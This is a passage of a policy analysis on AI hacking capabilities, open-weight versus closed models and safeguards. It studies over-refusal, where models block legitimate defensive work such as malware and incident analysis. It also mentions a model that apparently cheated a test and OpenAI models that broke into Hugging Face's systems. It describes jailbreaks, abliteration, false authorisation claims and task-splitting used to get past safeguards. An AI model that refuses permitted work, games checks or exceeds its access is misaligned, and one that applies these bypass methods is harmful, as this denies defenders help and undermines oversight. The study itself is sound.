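AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), separately found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. The results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the exact scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, with partial credit for each stage it reaches.

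| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | ExploitBench score | Complete attacks, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% | 0 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 76% | 20 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network takeover in one of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network. The earlier test of Mythos Preview also had no defenders.

The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not have used all of the skill shown in the table's last row. The Decoder suggests that such safeguards may also explain Kimi K3's weakness. The US government accuses Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so outputs copied from its models would contain few examples of them. If this is right, safeguards on hosted models slow the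 growth of attack skills in later published models. But the evidence is indirect, and any such effect did not last long.

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic later tested the model on ExploitBench, with ten attempts at each flaw. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and kept it from the public because it could produce such attacks. On this test, a published model nearly matched it in less than five months.

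Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index, which combines several tests. GLM-5.3 completed three of the thirteen attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Two tests from November suggest a smaller gap. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that, in simulated company networks built by the testing firm Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average and an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners completed 81 per cent. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. In another company's test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the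 flaws planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. That test included no Anthropic models, and a test that several models nearly complete cannot measure how much better the best of them are.

The newest models still outperform older ones on harder tests. AISI built a well-protected simulated network without deliberately including a way through it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, and a configuration error made the attack easier than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if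 published models stay four to seven months behind, one that can take over this network will appear between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could appear sooner, because GPT-6 Astra, which also succeeded, came out earlier.

### How long a restriction stays useful

Keeping a closed model's weights secret can protect its capability against people who depend on published models, but only until someone publishes an equally good one. It may protect nothing against a state that can steal the weights. Any delay between the closed model's release and the start of the restriction shortens the period of protection. The Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comply, and a rule written for a single model on that schedule would be useful for zero to three months.

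Controls already in place when a model appears avoid this delay. The Diffusion Rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, which would have released each model from control after roughly L months, so the protection was evidently expected to be temporary.

Defenders would need about 133 days to protect a typical organisation from a reported flaw, counting the usual 90 days before disclosure and Verizon's median of 43 days for a full fix. Four months (about 122 days) is too short, and seven months (about 213 days) is enough only for flaws found in the first 80 days. This estimate is cautious because many vendors release fixes well before the 90 days are up, but many organisations never install them.

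Restricting every new model would do more than restricting only one. Each model's protection would still expire, but by then a better closed model would exist, so attackers who rely on published weights would always be several months behind. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks the best models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, when a published model can handle tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, the best closed model can handle tasks of about 18 to 28 hours.

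Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, the same lag corresponds to tasks of about 25 to 50 hours. The difference in ability can therefore grow even as the lag in months shrinks.

Anyone can download a published model, so the lag is the same for a hospital and an extortionist, whereas Commey's model uses separate waiting times. If the closed model is available over the internet in the meantime, the hospital can use it to find and repair flaws, and the provider can try to stop the extortionist from using it for attacks. Keeping weights secret therefore hinders defenders much less than withholding the model altogether, as long as the hosted version accepts their requests.

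The lag is partly a result of policy. It would have been zero if Anthropic or OpenAI had published their best weights, and it might be longer if they could prevent distillation. A government therefore can't infer from a lag of only four months that secrecy is pointless.

### What defenders gain from open weights

A bank that uses a model to look for flaws in its software has to give the model its source code, and gets back a list of the software's weak points. It may not want another company to have either, especially one abroad. With open weights, the bank can run the model on its own machines, and AISI notes that no data then goes back to the developer. The bank can also adapt the model to its own systems and keep a version it has tested, whereas a provider can change or retire a hosted model at any time.

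A downloaded model also keeps working during a political dispute. Anthropic's customers had been without Fable 5 for four days when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes how the shutdown made businesses doubt that they could rely on American AI. A month later, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the company used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

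This independence has limits. Z.ai could withhold its next model, and a defender who stayed with GLM-5.2 would fall further behind each month. Large models need many chips, so a volunteer maintainer may have to rent them and so depend on a provider again. Defenders also have to trust a model that nobody fully understands. CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in emails or documents could make GLM-5.2 act against its user. The publicly known attacks all failed, but GLM-5.2 was less resistant to automated probing than the American models.

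### What attackers gain

The safeguards on published models are weak. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that required it to build a working attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's models. The researchers work for Anthropic, but the American and British institutes also found weak safeguards in earlier Chinese models.

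Attackers can also remove the refusals altogether. A common method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that thousands of models that others have altered this way are available to download.

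As in Commey's model, opportunistic attackers probably gain the most. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. It combined the two flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Professionals supervised it, so a beginner might have needed much longer, but the price would hardly deter anyone.

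A provider can notice suspicious requests and close an account, but nobody can do this when criminals run a model on their own machines. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects small groups to direct teams of AI agents through each stage of a break-in. His warning is more persuasive because he does not generally support restrictions, which he has argued would hurt defenders. Still, nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, which show what criminals could do with published models but not how many have done it.

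Restricting one more model does little if comparable weights are already public. OpenAI used this reasoning when it published gpt-oss in 2025, after training the model to behave maliciously and concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for this comparison rises with every release. If each new model is 10 per cent more capable than the last one published, every developer can truthfully call its own step small, but after eight releases the best public model is more than twice as capable as at the start.

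### Who profits from openness

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that makers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. These groups do need such tools, but Z.ai also sells subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month and charges for hosted access to the same models, and free weights are good advertising for both. Its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July.

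Nvidia profits from open-weight models through its chip sales. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that selling access to AI models was not his company's business and that he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system. A company in that position loses little revenue by publishing weights, and doing so takes customers from its rivals.

The opponents have interests as well. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, and a free model that costs a fraction as much to run could force them to lower their prices. Government testers sell no models, although CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American exports. Their tests found that the Chinese models are capable and cheap, as Z.ai claims, and that the models' safeguards do little to stop an attacker, as Anthropic claims.

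## Safeguards that refuse defenders

A provider that keeps its weights secret can refuse dangerous requests, but it sees only the customer's account and what they send. A hospital's security team that has caught an intruder may paste in the intruder's commands and ask what they do, while the intruder may paste in the same commands and ask why they failed. Both need a model that can analyze malicious code, and either can claim to have permission.

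### Telling a defender from an intruder

Models often accept or refuse a request based on the target's address. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) observed that Anthropic's coding agent refused to attack Wikipedia's address but agreed to attack one that normally means the user's own computer. Users can control where such addresses lead, so they can make a harmless test copy look like a live website, or the reverse.

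Jones and colleagues tested eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time when simple practice pages appeared under the addresses of real websites, but it never refused in a more realistic test, in which the researchers blended flawed pages into real websites from sectors such as healthcare and government. An agent checked what it was attacking and then refused in only 18 of the 800 realistic runs.

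The researchers conclude that agents cannot reliably verify authorisation. They propose that agents always refuse to attack live systems in government, healthcare, power and transport. This would deny some attackers help against hospitals, but it would also stop hospital staff from using an agent to test their own live systems.

Stated intentions are no more reliable than addresses. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for passwords and delete the logs. All three refused when the request had one introduction and complied when the same request had another.

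Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. They would consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise the answer would replace. They would weigh these factors against how much the answer would help defence and how often legitimate users make such requests. Defenders would then not need to prove their identity. But a defender and an attacker who send the same request would still get the same answer, and an attacker can split an operation into small requests that each look harmless.

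### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Providers refuse some legitimate requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, have a "safety margin" that blocks requests the company considers probably benign. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the government's order in June 2026, it added a classifier that blocks the reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards more than 99 per cent of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

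In a later post, Anthropic says it does not intend to block tasks such as log analysis, incident response and analysing malicious software. It does block penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, and the writing of exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic acknowledges that professionals do both every day, but expects to keep blocking both until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate, for example through verified-access programmes.

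A wider margin can block many more legitimate requests while stopping only a few more harmful ones. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 security requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the attackers' requests and 5 per cent of the others blocks 90 harmful requests and 495 legitimate ones. If the provider widens the margin so that the filter stops 99 per cent of the attackers' requests and 25 per cent of the others, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 2,475 legitimate ones.

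The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests and 1,980 more legitimate ones. It is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful request matters at least 220 times as much as answering a legitimate one. That may be true when the harmful request is for ransomware, but it is hardly true when the request is for a scan that any free tool can do.

### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known measurement of how safeguards hinder defenders. It analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 per cent.

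| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authority, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
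| Without a statement of authority | 11.6% |

The models' refusals depended on more than forbidden words. A statistical predictor that used the overall meaning of each prompt scored 0.83 at predicting which ones the models would refuse, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only attack vocabulary and statements of authority scored 0.57. Campbell and colleagues infer that the models refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, as many defensive requests inevitably are.

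The researchers suggest that statements of authority lead to more refusals because attackers often make false ones, so models may have learned to associate them with misuse. When the researchers removed these statements, refusals of the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Some of this fall may be chance, because they reworded prompts that the models had already refused, and repeating the original wording might also have avoided a refusal.

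Some of the results depend on few prompts. The rates in the table imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained attack vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues also report that models refused half of the prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a statement of authority, but the same calculation implies that there were only about ten of these.

The method of counting refusals is a bigger problem. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals and also counted evasive or vague answers as refusals. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35 per cent, while the program had found them in 50 per cent. One of the program's phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file might contain. The program may therefore have overcounted refusals of malware analysis in particular.

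All three models date from 2024. The study also has no matched group of attackers, as Campbell (2026) confirms in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*. The study shows that safeguards hinder defenders, but it doesn't measure how often the same models refuse attackers' requests, which could be 10 per cent of the time or 60 per cent.

### Refusals by newer models

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 430 known flaws and practice challenges. For each one, the models had to find and explain the flaw, write a minimal demonstration of it, and turn it into a working attack. Security experts rated each demonstration by how much work an attacker would still have to do. The researchers counted requests for explanations and for the less dangerous demonstrations as safe (587 requests) and the rest as risky (703).

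Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused every demonstration, however harmless, and between 28 and 62 per cent of safe requests overall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate, refusing only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused nearly half of them. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, refused more of the less dangerous demonstrations (93 per cent) than of the more dangerous ones (76 per cent).

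The three open-weight models, all Chinese, hardly ever refused. They completed 62 to 68 per cent of the safe requests and 59 to 64 per cent of the risky ones, counting only requests whose results the researchers could check. No closed model did as well on either group, and the five strictest completed none of the risky requests.

Providers' filters caused 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals, so a provider could change most of this behaviour without retraining the model. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's refusals were handovers, in which the filter passed the request to an older model. The researchers stopped the test at each handover and counted it as a refusal. A real defender might still have received useful help from the older model, so the figures for Opus 5.5 probably overstate what defenders lose.

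Saebo and colleagues also added claims about the user's role to 50 of the tasks. The claims had little effect on three of the five models tested with them. Opus 5.5 refused more safe requests after every such claim, much as the 2024 models had done in the competition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra instead accepted more risky requests, refusing 55 per cent of them without a claim and 21 per cent with the most effective one.

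The researchers ran each model only once. They also treated finding a flaw as always safe, although intruders look for flaws too, so some of the refusals they counted as mistakes may be deliberate. With Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic tries to block the discovery of complex flaws that other widely available models cannot find.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

When OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion. Its security team then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands and malicious code.

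The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face does not name the hosted models or say how much time it lost. The task was log analysis and incident response, neither of which Anthropic intends to block. The students' models had never refused log analysis and had refused incident response fairly rarely. The content of the logs seems to have mattered more than the team's purpose.

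In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) points out that Hugging Face could switch models quickly because its business is hosting open-weight models. Most organisations could not do this. Hugging Face advises others to test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A small hospital would probably have to arrange in advance to rent the chips to run it.

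Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but others used it as one. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the safeguards had impaired defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her that a team can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. His business is built around open models, but a security team with no stake in them could say the same.

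On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had been testing the hacking skills of the models that carried out the intrusion, with reduced refusals and without the filters it applies to customers. The company also added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders, but too late to help with the analysis that the safeguards had blocked.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards it applies to customers would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company has an interest in this finding and tested it only afterwards. But if it is right, the case is a poor example of safeguards that restrain only the defender. OpenAI had switched off the intruding models' safeguards, and someone trying the same thing through an ordinary account would probably have triggered them.

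### Are attackers unaffected?

Bianco writes that the adversary "pays none of this penalty". With its unstated steps filled in, the argument against safeguards is this:

1. Safeguards refuse some of defenders' legitimate requests.
2. Attackers can use models without effective safeguards.
3. Safeguards therefore cost attackers nothing.
4. Safeguards therefore harm defence overall.

The refusal studies and the Hugging Face case support the first step. The second step holds for anyone who controls an open-weight model, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026).

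The third step does not follow from the second, because an attacker who could avoid hosted models may still use them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Talos itself, which studied AI sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) described the study three weeks before Bianco's article appeared. The hackers mostly used closed models, and often overcame an initial refusal by claiming to be authorised.

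These logs show that safeguards are weak, but also that many attackers work where a provider can watch them. The sample is probably skewed, because hackers careless enough to expose their sessions may also be careless about which models they use. Someone who runs a model at home and secures the machine would not appear in the logs.

Even attackers who switch to another model may complete fewer tasks than they would without the safeguards. Suppose a hosted model can complete 80 per cent of the tasks that attackers and defenders give it, and its safeguards let through 70 per cent of defenders' requests and 10 per cent of attackers'. Some people can turn to an open-weight model after a refusal and others cannot. The table shows the share of tasks each group completes.

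| Group | No safeguards | Safeguards, open model completes 60% | Safeguards, open model completes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who can switch | 80% | 62% | 80% |
| Attackers who cannot switch | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Defenders who can switch | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| Defenders who cannot switch | 80% | 56% | 56% |

If the open model is weaker than the hosted one, attackers who can switch to it lose 18 percentage points and defenders who can switch lose 6, but defenders who cannot switch lose 24. If the open model is as good as the hosted one, attackers who can switch lose nothing, and Bianco's argument is correct for any defender who cannot switch. Open-weight models are still some months behind on the hardest hacking tasks, so the first case fits those tasks better. On routine tasks, open and hosted models are probably close to equal.

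The example leaves out the time it takes to switch models. An attacker chooses when to begin and can set up an unrestricted model beforehand, but a defender may not discover that a hosted model refuses until the intruder is inside.

### The value of watching hosted use

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group posed as a security company doing legitimate tests and split its operation into innocent-looking tasks, and the safeguards failed to stop individual requests. Claude did most of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets.

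But Anthropic noticed the pattern of activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. If the group had run a model on its own machines, the victims would have had to discover the intrusion themselves. The group was sophisticated and had other ways to get a capable model, yet it chose a hosted American one. Published models lagged further behind hosted ones then, so a similar group might choose differently now.

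Instead of refusing every doubtful request, a provider that monitors use can answer some of them, keep a record and look for suspicious patterns across many requests. This also partly addresses the problem of divided operations that Linder and colleagues describe. Defenders would meet fewer refusals, but an attacker might break into several organisations before the provider noticed.

Monitoring reduces defenders' privacy, and it can also get their accounts flagged for analysing an attack, as Delangue complained. Bans also have a drawback, because attackers may then move to models that nobody monitors. Bianco writes that state-sponsored groups have done this. Providers can report only the misuse they find, so it is hard to tell what share they catch.

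### The data that would settle the argument

To compare how safeguards affect attackers and defenders, researchers would need refusal and success rates for both groups on the same tasks. They would also need to know whether people reworded the request, switched models or gave up after a refusal, and how long that took. Saebo and colleagues measured refusals and success on the same tasks, but their study included no real attackers or defenders.

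Providers hold some of the missing data. They could compare refusal rates for identity-verified customers with those for accounts they later banned for attacks. This would probably make safeguards look too effective, because the banned accounts belong to the attackers who were easiest to notice. Bianco advises security teams to track how often models refuse them. If many teams pooled their figures, researchers could measure how often models refuse defenders without relying on providers.

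The student competition could supply both attackers and defenders, since professional attackers already take part. Organisers could record everyone's prompts and randomly assign each side models with or without safeguards, so that matches have safeguards on both sides, one side or neither. Each side should be free to switch to an open-weight model, as in reality. If attackers succeeded more often when both sides faced safeguards than when neither did, the safeguards would have hurt defence in that setting. The experiment would miss one benefit of hosted models, because professionals playing attackers have no reason to fear that a provider will report them.

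## Giving selected defenders access first

A provider that can't tell a defender's request from an intruder's can instead vet its customers in advance. It can then give approved defenders a more capable model, or abilities it normally blocks, while everyone else waits. The restriction helps defence if those defenders fix their systems before attackers obtain something similar. Policy researchers call this strategy differential access.

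### Three approaches and three kinds of defender

A framework from June 2025 describes three approaches to releasing AI models, with stricter approaches for models that are better at hacking. A developer that promotes access releases a lower-risk model widely, perhaps as open weights, and offers defenders early access or money to encourage them to adopt it. A developer that manages access lets verified users do more with the model than the public can, often in tiers. A developer that denies access by default gives the model only to a few carefully checked defenders, and might also use it to test other organisations' systems.

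The same framework ranks defenders by how much depends on them and how well they could use such a model. "Keystone defenders", such as Microsoft and the big cloud companies, rank high on both. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many water and power companies, provide vital services but lack the staff to use the model safely without help. The framework would give both groups access first. "Force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, come next because they have the skill to protect many other people. A small business with no security team belongs to none of these groups and would usually get only the public version. The paper proposing the framework warns that tiered access could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

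### Who got in

At first, Anthropic came close to denying access by default. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its launch announcement of 7 April, named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a search that uses 40 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens costs $1,250.

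Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including power, water and healthcare providers. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The project's 200 or so members were therefore at most about one in a thousand of those likely to need access.

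OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, has admitted individuals from the start. They can join by verifying their identity, and companies can request access for whole teams. In April OpenAI said it was extending the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also offered some of them a model that refuses less security work. By May defenders could use a later model of this kind, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through OpenAI's Daybreak initiative, according to The Hacker News (2026). Such programmes mainly help those who enrol before an emergency, but Hugging Face joined only after its July break-in.

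Anthropic moved towards managed access in October, when it merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security professionals. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms in force in early December.

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Target for a decision | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days | No default limit |
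| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems and similar | Organisations, which the US government helps to review | None | Up to 25 |

Every tier includes the newest Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without needing new approval for models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The organisations that Anthropic chose in the spring therefore kept the widest access.

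### European institutions

All eleven partners that Anthropic named in April are headquartered in the United States, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that spring, which is different from using it to repair a country's systems. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access in June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's announcement did not name the new members, so the number of European banks among them is unclear.

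Under the October terms, a European bank can apply for Defense or Red Team access, just as an American bank can. But the systems that transfer money between banks fall under the Specialized tier, so a European operator that wants to test them thoroughly needs approval through a process that involves the US government. The programme covers work on an organisation's own systems and, with a second approval, work for its customers. A banking regulator might have to persuade each bank it supervises to apply separately, because those banks are not its customers.

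Approval also doesn't guarantee continued access. Ten days after the June expansion, a US order led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 for all its customers.

### Small firms and volunteers

At first, volunteers received help mainly through other organisations. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many volunteer projects. In August it promised another $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

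In the same post, Anthropic announced a way to help defenders without letting them query the model directly. Security companies could build Mythos 5 into products that return only a finished result, such as a suggested fix or an alert. A hospital could then benefit from Mythos through a product it already uses, and an intruder who got into the hospital's account could not simply ask for an exploit. Business customers could have Mythos scan their own code, but a person had to approve every fix.

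Since October, volunteer maintainers and independent researchers have been able to apply for Defense access themselves. They need a paid Claude plan and a government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. This is a big improvement on April, but Defense access is much more limited than Red Team access. Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model 50 attempts at simulated attacks with each tier's safeguards. The public safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. The Defense safeguards blocked 46, and the other four attacks succeeded. The Red Team safeguards blocked none, and 34 attacks succeeded, about the same rate as with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

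The Defense tier deliberately blocks attacks, and most maintainers rarely need to stage a complete break-in. But an organisation that wants to know whether an intruder could get through its network does need to stage one, and small organisations are less likely to have staff who can do it by hand. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues that large companies and well-funded agencies can make up for restricted tools with skilled people, but small companies and public bodies lack those people and so need the tools. Her company has an interest in easier access, though she concedes that restrictions can slow the spread of attack skills and raise attackers' costs.

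### What members found and repaired

Members found far more flaws than they could fix quickly. Between April and July 2026 they confirmed at least 129,000 in their own systems, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software had added about 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these were serious. The figures come from only 33 reports by members, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Any total is approximate because members sorted their findings in different ways.

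By October, developers had released more than 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about seven patches per 100 flaws, although one patch can fix several flaws and some fixes may have come later.

Organisations that repaired their own code fixed the most flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox, according to the May update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Businesses using one of Anthropic's public models fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks. By the time of the update, open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, and serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

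The open-source results were still poor in the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic's public record showed 37,966 findings but only 217 repairs, 15 more than in early September, and calls this a failure. Comparing those two totals is too harsh, because the larger one appears to include every suspected flaw, whether or not anyone has checked it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* counts 4,866 findings that maintainers had received but not yet fixed. Adding the 217 repairs gives 5,083, of which maintainers had repaired about 4 per cent. The true share may be higher, because VulnCheck also found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic.

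Some of the reports were also wrong. The maintainers of curl had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once, so those maintainers had to sort them. In October the company wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

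### The race to deploy

Early access helps defenders only if they put their protection in place before two other events: attackers finding a substitute, and the model's public release. Proposition 5 in Commey's paper gives the chance of this. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders finish deploying, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and T the length of the defender-first window, all measured in years. If the two waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed, the chance that a defender finishes first is

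μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T)).

The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the attacker if there were no public release. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers nearly 13. With a one-year window, the first factor is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 0.97, so defenders' chance is their product, about 70 per cent. In a much less favourable case, μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, so defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. The same window gives defenders a chance of about 11 per cent.

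| Length of window | μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 | μ = 0.5, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 42% | 8% |
| Six months | 60% | 10% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No public release | 72% | 11% |

A longer window does little for defenders who deploy slowly, because attackers will probably find a substitute first. Faster repair helps much more. If defenders in the second case could deploy in about five months instead of two years, their chance of finishing first within a year would rise from 11 to 38 per cent.

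The repair figures suggest that many defenders are slower than Commey's baseline. If only a tenth of them finish within six months, μ is about 0.21, and even with the baseline λ of 0.95 their chance of finishing first within a year is about 12 per cent. This is why Commey would tie the window to milestones, such as patches tested and open-source components covered, rather than to a date.

A developer can't lengthen the window once someone else publishes a comparable model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. If that release ended the window, the April partners had less than five months and the June partners less than three. At Commey's baseline rates, their chances of finishing first were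 about 54 and 41 per cent respectively. Maintainers who gained direct access in October had no window by this measure. But GLM-5.3 was weaker on other tests, and Glasswing members had moved to newer versions of Mythos, so the members probably kept some of their lead.

### Leaks from the people admitted

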